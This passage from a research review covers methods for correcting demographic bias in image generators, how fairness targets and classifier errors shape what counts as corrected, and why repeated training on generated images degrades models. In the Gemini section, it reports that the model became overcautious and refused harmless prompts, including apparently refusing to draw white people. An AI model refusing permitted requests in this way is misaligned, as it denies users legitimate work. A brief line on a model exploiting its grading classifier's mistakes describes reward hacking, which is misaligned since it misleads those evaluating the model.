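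For each one, Stable Diffusion generates bad examples with the same layout. An add-on called ControlNet copies the depth of the scene, and the prompt is a plain caption followed by the country, such as "in Korea". The good and bad images then differ mainly in how they depict the culture. The model being trained produces its own version x of the scene, and the loss compares it with the good image g and a bad image b:

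max(0, d(x, g) − λ d(x, b) + m)

Here d is a distance between image features, λ sets the weight of the bad example, and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero once x is sufficiently closer to the good image than to the bad one.

Liu and colleagues asked 51 people from the five countries to rank images from four versions of the model by offensiveness, from 1 (least offensive) to 4 (most offensive). The original model's average rank was 3.07, and the full method's was 1.78. The version with every component except the bad examples averaged 2.30, and participants judged the full method less offensive than that version 62% of the time. Adding the model's own images as bad examples therefore helped more than using the real photographs alone, although Indian participants as a group preferred the version without the bad examples.

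SCoFT corrects how a model depicts a group the user has named. Liu and colleagues say that generating varied people from a generic prompt is a separate goal, which they did not focus on. They show more varied results for "a photo of a person" but don't quantify the change.

### Neon and later methods

Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, removed the extra sampling cost by extrapolating the networks' weights instead of their scores:

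new weights = (1 + w) × base weights − w × copy weights

This produces a single network that runs as fast as the original. On unconditional CIFAR-10, Neon's FID was 1.38, slightly better than the 1.41 of SIMS alone. On FFHQ-64, Neon reached 1.12 using 18,000 synthetic faces and less than 1% of the original training computation. Unlike SIMS, Neon also works on models that don't use diffusion.

The theory behind Neon suggests why it might help rare groups. Most samplers favour images to which the model already assigns high probability, so a copy of the model trained on their output concentrates on common content. Reversing that change moves probability back towards rarer content. A control experiment supports this account, as Neon brought no improvement when the copy was trained on artificially corrupted photographs instead of generated images. The theory also predicts that Neon would do harm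 if the sampler favoured improbable images, and a small experiment on a bell curve confirmed this.

The measurements are also consistent with this. Recall rose as w increased and peaked near the best FID, while precision fell throughout. On FFHQ-64, precision dropped from about 0.78 with no extrapolation to 0.40 at w = 3, well beyond the best setting of 1 to 1.5. Jain and colleagues' faces showed the opposite pattern, gaining precision and losing recall. But higher recall could come from more varied backgrounds or poses, and the Neon experiments don't include counts of faces by race, gender or age.

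Two follow-ups from 2026 also focus on quality. Batsell, Walker and Baraniuk (2026), in *Improving Generative Model Self-Training with Geometrically Modified Outputs*, exaggerate the flaws in the synthetic images before training the copy, so that the copy shows more clearly what to avoid. Neon lowered one ImageNet model's FID from 8.34 to 7.32 with ordinary images and to 6.25 with exaggerated ones. With SIMS-style guidance, exaggeration improved FID from 7.59 to 6.92. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Frozen Pixel-Space Diffusion Model Can Guide Itself with Its Own Samples*, replace the copy with a small network attached to a middle layer of the unchanged model. The network learns to make a rough prediction from the model's own images, and the sampler steers away from that prediction. This improved one large model's FID from 1.86 to 1.67. Neither study appears to have tested demographic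 bias.

Kim and colleagues came closest to such a test by changing what ordinary guidance steers away from. Guidance subtracts the model's prediction for an empty prompt, which leans towards women in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, so it pushes the output towards men. They shifted the encoding of the empty prompt along a male–female direction, by an amount chosen for each occupation to keep the share of women as steady as possible across guidance strengths.

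They tested this on 33 occupations. At FLUX.2's worst guidance strength, the female share was on average 44.3 percentage points from 50%, and the change reduced that gap to 36.0. For race in Stable Diffusion 3, the average bias score fell from 48.3 to 45.1. Adjusting how strongly the subtracted prediction leans toward each group can thus reduce real demographic bias, as the SIMS experiment would suggest. But a gap of 36 points still means a gender split of about 86 to 14, and they didn't use a copy trained on the model's own images.

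## What counts as corrected, and can the tests show it?

Whether retraining has corrected a generator depends on the target shares of each group in its images, and the method doesn't determine which target is right. In most studies, the target is equal shares. In others, it is the shares found in a real population, or shares that depend on what the prompt asks for.

### Three kinds of target

Teo et al. say fairness in generative models is more often defined as equal representation than as equal image quality for every group. Jain et al. and Esposito et al. both aim for equal representation. This target requires no population statistics and no decision about which population to match, but it depends on the list of categories. Splitting a category in two roughly doubles the combined target share for the people in it.

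Wei and colleagues instead compare generated faces with the world's population. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user choose the target mix. In their system, a language model looks up the demographic make-up of an occupation, gives its sources and a confidence score, and writes prompts that name each group in the right proportions. Their example for doctors is 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. A generator that matched these figures would have a fairness discrepancy of 0 when measured against them, but 0.37 when measured against a target of 25% for each group.

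| Target | Share of doctors who should be Black |
|---|---|
| Equal shares of four racial categories | 25% |
| World population | about 17% |
| Equal shares of six racial categories | 16.7% |
| Occupational statistics in the example | 5.8% |

Population shares describe something real, but a generator that matches an occupation's statistics also reproduces the effects of whatever barriers keep a group out of that occupation. Someone still has to choose between national and global figures, and for a prompt such as "a happy person" there are no figures to match. For such prompts, Nizam and Davis's system defaults to equal shares of six skin types unless the user specifies something else.

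Google has defended a target that depends on context. Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, argued that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want a range of people, but someone who asks for a white veterinarian, or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. This target is probably closest to what most users want, but it is also the hardest to specify, because a developer has to decide which prompts call for variety.

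Some researchers leave the choice of target to others. *FairGen* (2025) treats the definition of a fair distribution as outside its scope because it may depend on the use. Nizam and Davis ask developers to declare a target and report how closely the output matches it. They acknowledge that this doesn't make the target a good one, but it lets critics distinguish a bad target from a failure to reach it.

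### The Gemini episode

In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after launching it. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users had received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that Gemini had apparently refused to draw white people. Chief executive Sundar Pichai called the results "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff reported by Michigan Public (2024).

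Raghavan named two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. The episode shows that a model can meet its target on neutral prompts and still fail because the correction also affects other prompts. It isn't evidence about retraining on balanced images in particular, because Raghavan didn't explain how the tuning worked.

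*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off. Its method changes a diffusion model's internal activity during generation so that the image shows a randomly chosen group. A gate first checks whether the prompt already specifies a group and, if it does, blocks the correction. In tests on the model SANA-1.5, the researchers varied how readily the gate allowed the correction. The gap is the average distance of the female share from 50%, so 0 is parity and 0.5 is the worst case.

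| Gate setting | Gender gap on neutral prompts | Correct images when the prompt says "male" | Correct images when it says "female" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.463 | 100% | 100% |
| Default | 0.153 | 100% | 100% |
| Looser | 0.070 | 100% | 90% |
| Loosest | 0.065 | 56% | 59% |

The last step hardly reduced the gap but made the model nearly ignore the requested gender. If the test had used only neutral prompts, the loosest setting would have ranked first. Prompts that only imply a group, such as "a Viking", are harder still, because the researchers set the gate's threshold using prompts that name a group.

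### Diversity-washing

Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, object to the synthetic images themselves. They use "diversity-washing" for synthetic data that only superficially answers criticism of a dataset's make-up. One example is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, which contains 100,000 computer-generated faces built from scans of 511 people. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and several other groups had even fewer. The variety among the Black men in the dataset therefore comes from altering the hair, expressions and clothes of 30 people.

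Norman had also used a commercial tool to create faces for testing facial recognition, asking for race to vary at random. The resulting set had equal numbers of men and women and looked diverse at first, but most of the faces were white because the tool lacked variations for Black women, Asian people and Middle Eastern people.

Both examples come from graphics software that assembles faces from scans, whereas GANs and diffusion models learn from photographs. The objection still applies to these models because rebalancing their output adds no information about a group. It is strongest when a developer presents a balanced synthetic set as a substitute for photographs of more people, and weaker when the developer claims only that a model now draws women as doctors more often, since that can be true even if the pictures contain nothing new.

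Developers can report how many real people each group's synthetic images are based on, and measure variety within each group as well as each group's share of the images. Whitney and Norman recommend keeping records of where data came from, which also matter for consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on deceptively collected data, and synthetic copies make that data harder to trace. Retraining without the original photographs, which Jain and colleagues present as good for privacy, could therefore also hide that the photographs were taken without permission.

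Whitney and Norman's more ambitious proposal is for the groups concerned to create the synthetic data themselves. SCoFT went partway by having people with years of experience of five countries choose the photographs.

### How classifier errors distort a share

Once developers have a target, they usually use a classifier to count the groups. *Balancing Act* (2024), which steers diffusion models towards equal shares, computes the fairness discrepancy this way and assumes that its classifier is highly accurate. Teo and colleagues tested whether high accuracy is enough.

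The earlier formula for label errors also gives the measured share. Here p is the group's true share, a is the classifier's sensitivity (the fraction of the group it catches) and b is its false-positive rate (the fraction of everyone else it admits):

measured share = ap + b(1 − p)

With a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the measured share is right only when the true share is about 29%. It is too high for rarer groups and too low for more common ones.

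Teo and colleagues paid people to label about 9,000 images from each of two GANs and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion, then compared these labels with the classifiers' counts. They also applied a correction called CLEAM, which rearranges the formula:

true share ≈ (measured share − b) / (a − b)

For StyleGAN2, a ResNet-18 classifier correctly labelled 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men, so b, the share of men it labelled as women, was 1.7%. It labelled 61.0% of the images as women, and correcting for its errors gives (0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017) = 0.638, or 63.8%.

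| Generator or prompt | Classifier | Women, by hand labels | Measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | ResNet-18 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2 | VGG-16 | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual" | CLIP | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a person" | CLIP | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

The error figures in the paper are relative to the true share, so the first row shows an improvement from 4.98% to 0.62%. For the prompt "an individual", the error fell from 9.14% to 0.05%. The second row shows the greatest danger, since VGG-16, which was right 86% of the time on average, made a clearly skewed generator look almost balanced.

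Generating more images doesn't solve the problem, because a larger sample would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. Each measurement used 30 batches of 400, and the 95% confidence interval for ResNet-18, 60.2% to 61.8%, excluded the true share.

Teo and colleagues point out that three earlier methods reported relative fairness improvements of 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%, all smaller than the smallest error they found for StyleGAN2 with any of their classifiers. This casts doubt on those results but doesn't refute them. If the same classifier measures two models and makes errors at the same rates on both, the measured difference in a group's share of images is a − b times the true difference, where a is the fraction of that group's images it labels correctly and b is the fraction of other images it wrongly assigns to the group. The errors then make a real improvement look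 slightly smaller, and can't make one appear where there is none.

### Accuracy changes with the images

A classifier's error rate can vary with the attribute it labels, however. On Esposito and colleagues' 750 hand-labelled images, BLIP-2 was right 99.9% of the time on gender but only 63.4% on skin tone. Classifier error is therefore a minor concern for their gender results and a serious one for their skin-tone results. Correcting the skin-tone results would require knowing how often BLIP-2 mistakes each of the three tones for each of the others, as overall accuracy isn't enough.

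Labelling errors can also make a correction look less effective than it was. Gaintseva and colleagues compared CLIP's labels with those of GPT-4o, a more capable model that they had checked against two human annotators. Of the people GPT-4o labelled white, CLIP gave the same label to only 26% in images from SDXL and 5% in images from SANA-1.5, often labelling the others Latino or Asian. CLIP therefore underestimated the share of white people in the original output. EquiSteer reduced SDXL's racial gap by 35% when measured with CLIP's labels, but by 65% when measured with GPT-4o's.

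*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports far better results for CLIP, which was 95.3% accurate on race. The FairFace classifier scored 95.7% on race and 99.7% on gender, and DeepFace scored 88% on race and 93% on gender. But the test images came from prompts that named the group, and the paper left out Middle Eastern and Latino people because classifiers often confuse them with other groups. When Chen and colleagues tested FairFace on 518 images from neutral prompts, it scored 90.9% on race and 92.1% on gender. Prompts that name a group may produce people who look more typical of it and so are easier to classify.

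Human labels have limits too. Gaintseva and colleagues' annotators agreed on race only about 80% of the time, so the "true" racial share is uncertain. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) replaced images whenever its three annotators disagreed or were unsure about a person's gender, until they were unanimous. This excludes people whose gender is ambiguous from the test, although a debiasing method may well produce more of them.

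### When one classifier selects and grades

Jain and colleagues graded the retrained model with the same classifier that had selected its training images, as did Esposito and colleagues in their skin-tone experiment. In the earlier example of label contamination, only 33% of a "balanced" set actually showed the minority. Suppose a retrained model reproduces that set perfectly and is graded by the same classifier, which has a 2% false-positive rate.

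If the classifier's errors are random, it mislabels only 2% of the new majority images, and the measured minority share is about 33%, which reveals the problem. But if the classifier tends to mislabel majority faces in dim light, those faces entered the training set as minority images, and the retrained model has learned to generate many of them. The classifier mislabels them again, so the measured minority share is about 50% and the test misses the problem.

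| | True minority share | Share the classifier reports | After correction with the old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Retrained, random errors | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Retrained, repeated errors | 33% | 50% | 52% |

In the last row, Teo and colleagues' correction makes the estimate slightly worse. Retraining has made the confusing images common, so the false-positive rate has risen from 2% to about 25%. The correction would work if the error rates were measured again on the retrained model's images, but someone would have to label a sample of them by hand. Real classifiers probably make both kinds of error, so the reported figure would be between 33% and 50%.

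The same problem affects methods that use a classifier as a training signal. Chen and colleagues checked whether their model was exploiting the classifier's mistakes instead of becoming more balanced. They concluded that the improvement was genuine because the fairness score rose along with the training reward. But the same classifiers produce both numbers, so the two would rise together even if the model were exploiting their mistakes. Onoda and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they used separate evaluators.

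A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the study of multi-person images, FairFace, CLIP and DeepFace agreed closely on both race and gender, so any one of them is a reasonable substitute for the others on those images. But all three can still be wrong about the same unusual face.

### What the usual counts miss

Separate counts of gender and race can look perfect while a combined group, such as Black women, is missing. But counting combinations requires the classifier to get several labels right at once. On Chen and colleagues' test images, FairFace was right more than 90% of the time on each of gender, age and race, but got all three right for only 77.8% of the images. Errors can also fall mainly on one combination, which an average accuracy would hide. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites a 2018 audit in which commercial gender classifiers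 were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on more than 30% of darker-skinned women, a gap that vendors later reduced.

The results leave out people the labels don't cover. Only 596 of Esposito and colleagues' 89,000 training prompts asked for non-binary people, and BLIP-2 then sorted everyone in the output into male or female, so the results can't show whether non-binary people became more or less common. A third label wouldn't fully solve this, because a classifier can judge only appearance, and being non-binary is a matter of identity. Onoda and colleagues likewise caution that their labels describe perceived attributes and exclude non-binary people.

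Race raises a similar difficulty, so Nizam and Davis measure skin tone instead. They locate the face, compute an angle from its colour values, and convert the angle to one of six skin types. This avoids guessing anyone's ancestry, but race and skin tone don't correspond one to one. A generator can therefore meet a racial target by drawing only the lightest-skinned members of each group.

Group shares also don't measure how a generator depicts people. Half of its doctors might be women, all of them young and posed like models. Esposito and colleagues list sexualised portrayals of women and income stereotypes among the biases they hope to address later. Asking people from the depicted group, as SCoFT did, seems the most direct test of depiction, because a classifier that only recognises women cannot tell a respectful picture of a woman from a demeaning one.

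Other gaps involve attributes that nobody thought to label. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues search for these with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a diffusion model's internal activity into separate features. For each feature, they measure the fraction of images in which it is active, ν, and how far the images that activate it differ from the average image, d. They then rank the features by

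d(1 − ν)

A high score points to something both rare and distinctive, which people can identify by looking at the images. For doctors, the attribute might be a suit instead of a white coat. The method won't reveal a group that is missing altogether. Vice and colleagues use a simpler method, counting objects that the prompt didn't request. This can expose patterns such as apples always appearing on trees, but it depends on a captioning model detecting those objects.

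### Designing a sound test

A sound test would start with a written target for each kind of prompt, including prompts that name a group and prompts whose setting implies one. Developers would set these targets before retraining so that they couldn't later choose the ones closest to the finished model's results.

People would then label random samples of images from the original and retrained models without knowing which model produced each image, and could answer "unclear". With 1,000 images per model, the margin of error for a share near one half is about 3 percentage points. That is small enough to detect the 17-point error in the circular example, so measuring a single share doesn't require a classifier.

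Classifiers are still useful for larger counts. A combined group with a 2% share would appear only about 20 times in 1,000 images, and testing 50 occupations requires 50 separate counts. For this work, developers could use a classifier that played no part in selecting the training images, and correct its counts with error rates from the hand-labelled sample of the same model's images.

The test should report results for each prompt as well as for all prompts together, because one can improve while the other gets worse. In Gaintseva and colleagues' hand-labelled images from SANA-1.5, pooled over eight occupations, the share of women fell from 36% to 24% after the correction. Yet in a larger set labelled by GPT-4o, the average gap within each occupation narrowed from 0.48 to 0.15. With only 50 hand-labelled images before the correction and 50 after, the fall could be chance. But a pooled share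 can also look balanced at first because female nurses offset male chief executives, then become less balanced as each occupation improves.

Developers would measure recall within each group against photographs of that group and ask some of its members to judge the depictions. They would repeat the retraining several times to see how much the results vary by chance, and add the unbalanced control run missing from Jain and colleagues' experiments to isolate the effect of rebalancing. The extra training runs would be expensive, but hand-labeling images would not. Jain and colleagues generated 13.5 million images for their face experiment, and hand-labeling 2,000 more would have shown how much of the reported balance was real.

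## Why does repeated training on generated data degrade a model?

A generator's images are an imperfect copy of what it learned, and a model trained on those images copies them imperfectly too. Generating images and training the next model on them is called a round, and a series of rounds is a self-consuming loop. Errors from each round enter the next round's training data unmarked, so the next model learns them and adds its own. Jain and colleagues' retrained GAN went through a single round. Whether one round does much harm depends on the kind of error, since some errors matter after one round and others only after thousands.

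### Where the errors come from

Model collapse became widely known through work by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text from the one before. Predictions of real text got worse, and later models produced some sentences that the original would never have written. Keeping a random 10% of the original text in every round made the decline minor. They trace the damage to three kinds of error:

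- **Sampling error.** A finite sample misses rare cases. A feature found in one image in 100,000 is absent from a random set of 50,000 about 61% of the time, and a model trained on that set has no evidence that the feature exists.
- **Limits of the model's design.** A single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks puts too much probability in the gap between them, however large the sample.
- **Limits of the training procedure.** Training can settle on a poor fit even when the model could represent the data well.

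Generating more images reduces only the sampling error.

Variety also shrinks when developers favour typical images by picking the best ones by hand, using truncation in a GAN, or using guidance in a diffusion model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad and colleagues call this sampling bias and measure it with λ, which runs from 1 (no bias) to 0 (only the most typical images). λ is the truncation level for a GAN and 1/(1 + w) for a diffusion model with guidance strength w.

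### How variety shrinks

A bell curve, or Gaussian, shows how variety can disappear even when the model's design is perfect. Suppose each "image" is a single number, and the real numbers follow a Gaussian with variance 1. In every round, the current curve generates n = 100 numbers, and maximum likelihood fits a new curve to them. The new mean is the sample's average, and the new variance is the average squared distance from it. A sample lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true mean, so the expected variance shrinks a little:

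expected new variance = old variance × (n − 1)/n = old variance × 0.99

After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. Most runs end up lower, because a few runs in which the variance happened to grow pull up the average. In the median run, about 13% is left.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when computing the variance removes the 1% loss and keeps the expected variance at 1. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance still falls to zero in practically every run. This happens because a random rise and fall of the same percentage don't cancel out. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise, for example, leaves 99% of the original variance. With this correction, the median run retains about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds. The mean also drifts, since each round centres its curve on the previous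 round's sample and nothing pulls it back towards the real data.

This process is slow with large samples. Suresh and colleagues find that the number of rounds it takes for the variance to vanish grows roughly in proportion to n, so with 50,000 numbers per round it would take tens of thousands of rounds. An image generator must estimate far more than two quantities from each sample, so its sampling errors could build up faster, but the example gives little reason to expect visible damage within five rounds.

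Sampling bias reduces variance much faster than sampling error does. In the Gaussian version that Alemohammad and colleagues analyse, the bias multiplies the variance of the generated numbers by λ before the next fit. With λ = 0.7, one round removes 30% of the variance and five rounds remove 83%. Sampling error alone would take about 35 rounds to remove 30% with 100 numbers per round, and nearly 18,000 rounds with 50,000.

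### How a group disappears by chance

Suppose a group makes up 4% of a model's output. Each new model trains on a random sample of the previous model's images and reproduces the sample's proportions exactly, so sampling is the only source of error. The group's expected share stays at 4% in every round, but its actual share drifts at random. In the first round, the share typically changes by about 2 percentage points if the sample has 100 images and by 0.09 points if it has 50,000.

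The drift continues until the share reaches 0% or 100%, and one of the two must eventually happen. It stops there because groups with no images in the training set can't come back. If P is the probability that the group ends at 100%, its expected final share is P × 100% + (1 − P) × 0%, which must equal the 4% it started with. So P is 4%, and the group disappears with probability 96%.

Suresh and colleagues show that the time a model takes to lose an item is roughly proportional to how many times the item appears in the original data. By their formula, a group with 4 images out of 100 has about an even chance of disappearing within 10 rounds. A group with 2,000 images out of 50,000 takes nearly 6,000 rounds to reach the same chance.

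Chance is therefore a poor explanation when a large image generator loses a whole group. Truncation removed Black faces from StyleGAN2's output without any retraining. Even a small systematic error has a larger effect than chance because it accumulates in the same direction every round. If each new model generated a group 5% less often than the group appeared in its training data, the group's share would fall from 4% to about 2.4% in ten rounds. Rare features within a group, such as a particular hairstyle or type of clothing, are more easily lost by chance because they may appear in only a handful of images.

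### Three kinds of loop

Alemohammad and colleagues distinguish loops by the real data available in each round:

- In a **fully synthetic loop**, every model after the first trains only on generated images.
- In a **synthetic augmentation loop**, every model trains on generated images plus the same fixed set of real ones.
- In a **fresh data loop**, every model trains on generated images plus newly collected real ones.

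Alemohammad and colleagues ran two fully synthetic loops, training every model from scratch. One was the StyleGAN2 experiment on FFHQ in which truncation sped up the loss of recall, and the other used a diffusion model on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Without truncation, the faces developed a cross-hatched pattern that became stronger each round. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2's design may cause the pattern. Sampling error seems an unlikely explanation, because missing rare images should remove features rather than add a regular texture to every face.

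Without guidance, the diffusion model's digits drifted away from real ones and blended into each other, and by the tenth round they were illegible. With weak guidance (λ = 0.8, or w = 0.25), they stayed legible, but the model came to draw each digit nearly the same way every time, and recall fell to zero. Because this model takes the wanted digit as an input, a developer could easily keep the ten digits in equal shares, but that would not have prevented the loss of variety within each digit.

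In the synthetic augmentation loop for faces, every model was trained on all 70,000 photographs, plus 70,000 images from each earlier model. Precision and recall still fell, though more slowly than with generated images alone. The diffusion model also declined more slowly when its training data included real digits, and more slowly still when its generated images came from all earlier models instead of just the last one. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of real data delays the damage but can't prevent it.

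However, when each round added 2,000 fresh real digits to 2,000 generated ones, FID levelled off after a few rounds, and it reached the same level whether the first model had trained on 2,000 or 3,000 real digits. In simulations with Gaussians, a modest amount of generated data improved the model because it carried information from real samples in earlier rounds. Too much made the model worse, and stronger sampling bias reduced how much could be used without harm.

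### Keeping enough real data

Other researchers dispute the conclusion that a fixed set of real data only delays collapse. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, study a loop that keeps all the real data and adds r generated images for each real one. They prove that retraining is stable if the first model is good enough and

r(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

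Here ε is the distance between the real distribution and the best model the design allows, and L and α are constants that describe the shape of the training objective. If the design can match the real data perfectly, ε is 0 and the condition becomes r < 1/2. Each round then divides the model's remaining error by at least (1 − r)/r. With one generated image for every four real ones, the error falls to a third or less each round.

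That result assumes unlimited samples. If samples are finite, and under a further assumption about how quickly training improves with more data, the model stays close to the best one instead of reaching it. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a loop that doesn't meet it may not collapse.

Bertrand and colleagues tested repeated retraining with EDM. On CIFAR-10, retraining was stable at every ratio they tried, up to equal numbers of real and generated images. On FFHQ at 64 pixels, it was stable only with fewer than about one generated face for every two real ones. Training on generated images alone made the models diverge on both datasets. EDM's precision fell over the rounds while its recall rose. Sampling bias has the opposite effect, so repeated retraining doesn't always reduce variety first.

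The findings of Bertrand and colleagues and of Alemohammad and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions do. In the StyleGAN2 augmentation loop, the training set contained as many generated images as photographs by the second model and five times as many by the sixth. The digit experiment used equal numbers of each. Both experiments used a higher ratio of generated to real images than the theorem covers. Bertrand and colleagues also fine-tuned each model from the previous one for a limited time, which keeps successive models similar, whereas Alemohammad and colleagues trained each model from scratch.

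### Replacing data or accumulating it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that the most alarming results come from discarding old data after each round. They compare two cases in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If c is the first model's expected error and each round generates the same amount of data, then after n rounds

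error when new data replace old = c × n

error when data accumulate = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ 1.65c

In the second case, round i supplies only 1/i of the training data. Its noise therefore has 1/i of its usual effect on the model and 1/i² of its usual effect on the squared error. The 1/i² terms never add up to more than π²/6, about 1.65, even though the real data shrink toward zero as a share of the total.

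Much of the benefit of accumulating data comes from the real data it retains. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a loop in which the latest model generates the entire training set, which grows each round to match the size of the accumulated data. Error then grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, more slowly than under plain replacement but without an upper limit.

They found a similar contrast in language models, a diffusion model for molecular shapes, and variational autoencoders, an older type of image generator that learns by compressing and reconstructing pictures. The autoencoders trained on about 200,000 celebrity photographs. When generated faces replaced the data each round, the models eventually produced essentially one face. When generated faces were added to the existing data instead, the models kept major differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses and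 accessories, and their error kept rising slowly.

Later theory has focused on how much data a loop needs. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) show that error can stay bounded even in a fully synthetic loop if the sample size grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds. If the sample doubles every round, the final error in a Gaussian's estimated mean is at most twice that of the first model. But by the twentieth round, the synthetic set would be about a million times the size of the original data. If the fitting method is substantially biased, the sample must grow faster still.

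*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that including enough human data in the training loop can prevent collapse, but that small, fixed proportions are not enough. It treats the exact amount needed as an open question. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) is more pessimistic, describing collapse as inevitable without real data and generally irreversible, though it lists keeping real data in every round as a countermeasure.

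### What each side means by collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. For example, in the StyleGAN2 loop with a fixed set of photographs, FID doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted this as collapse because the model had moved away from the real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same curve as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

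Under another definition, a model collapses when it stops improving as its training set grows. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts a theoretical result, called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can have this effect. A model could meet this definition without getting worse from round to round.

| Source | What counts as collapse | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Rare content disappears, and later the output barely resembles the original | Inevitable when each model trains only on the last one's output |
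| Alemohammad and colleagues | The expected distance from the real data grows over the rounds | Happens without enough fresh real data |
| Suresh and colleagues | A quantity such as the variance or a word's frequency falls to zero | Inevitable in simple fully synthetic loops, but slow |
| Bertrand and colleagues | The model ends up producing a single output | Avoidable with a good first model and enough real data |
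| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Error grows without limit | Avoidable if data accumulate |

Schaeffer and colleagues think catastrophic or unlimited growth in error is unlikely for large models trained on web data, because developers keep their old data. They expect such models to lose some rare content, but can't say how much or how quickly. They point out that research on replacing and accumulating data has measured average error and hasn't established what happens under the other definitions.

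For a developer trying to correct representation bias, the most important definition of degradation is the loss of rare content, which average error measures poorly. If a model's error started equal across groups and then tripled for a 4% group alone, average error would rise by only 8%. A model can therefore get much worse for a small group even when its average error is proven to stay bounded.

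### A single corrective round

Retraining once on a balanced synthetic set, with no real photographs, is the first round of a fully synthetic loop. The guarantees from Bertrand and colleagues and from Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't apply, because they require the original data. The proofs that collapse is inevitable don't apply either, because they describe what happens over many rounds. Training one model on another's output is also common. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives the example of a small "student" model that learns from a larger "teacher", and distinguishes this from a cycle in which generated data repeatedly return to the training pool.

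One round adds little sampling error if the synthetic set is large. In Xu and colleagues' Gaussian example, the expected squared error in the mean after a single synthetic round is

1/n + 1/m

where n is the number of real samples and m the number of synthetic ones. With FFHQ's roughly 2,800 Black faces and Jain and colleagues' 50,000 synthetic ones, the second term adds only 5.6% to the error that the original model already had. The comparison is generous, since it assumes that the 50,000 faces are independent random samples and that the model fits them perfectly. Still, it suggests that the number of synthetic faces wasn't the main problem.

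The other errors can degrade a model immediately, even when it has plenty of generated data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeatedly replaced their molecule model's training data with generated data, most of the decline came in the first round. In the SIMS experiments, fine-tuning an ImageNet model once on 1.5 million of its own images more than doubled its FID.

Truncation, strict classifier thresholds and narrow latent searches can also introduce sampling bias into a balanced set. In the Gaussian example, one round of such bias removed as much variety as thousands of rounds of sampling error, so it could explain much of the drop in recall in Jain and colleagues' face model.

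The largest study of a single round concerns text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. Models trained entirely on rephrased web pages did about as well as those trained on the original web text, while models trained entirely on newly generated textbooks did noticeably worse. A mixture with one third textbooks eventually beat web text alone, but a mixture with two thirds did not. Rephrasing may preserve some of the original document's variety. A balanced set of generated faces is closer to the textbooks because its images are not based on individual originals, though results for text may not carry over to images.

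Jain and colleagues expected that retraining only once would limit the risk of collapse. They are therefore right about errors that build up over many rounds, but one round can still remove much of a model's variety. The risk also grows if a developer repeats the process, for example by correcting gender first and then using the corrected model to make the data for correcting race. Generating a new training set from the original model, with targets for both gender and race, would avoid the extra round.

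## Do biases grow when models train on generated data?

Quality and bias can change independently in a self-consuming loop, which might produce blurry faces in the right proportions or sharp faces that are nearly all white. In experiments, bias grew in some loops, hardly changed in others, and occasionally shrank. Much of the difference depends on whether each model reproduces the proportions in its training data or exaggerates them, and on how much real data enters each round.

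### A limit on the growth of bias

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, derived an upper limit on how far bias can grow when models label some of the data that later models train on. In each round, people tag m new photos and a model tags k more, and the next model trains on all the photos tagged so far. The limit assumes that every model exaggerates the skew in its training data by at most δ. For example, if 70% of the training tags read "woman" and the model gives that tag to 75% of similar photos, it has exaggerated the skew by 5 percentage points.

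The next model learns from the exaggerated tags and adds an exaggeration of its own, but the human tags dilute what it inherits. The model supplies only a fraction r = k/(m + k) of each round's new tags, so the total never exceeds

δ + rδ + r²δ + … = δ/(1 − r) = δ × (m + k)/m

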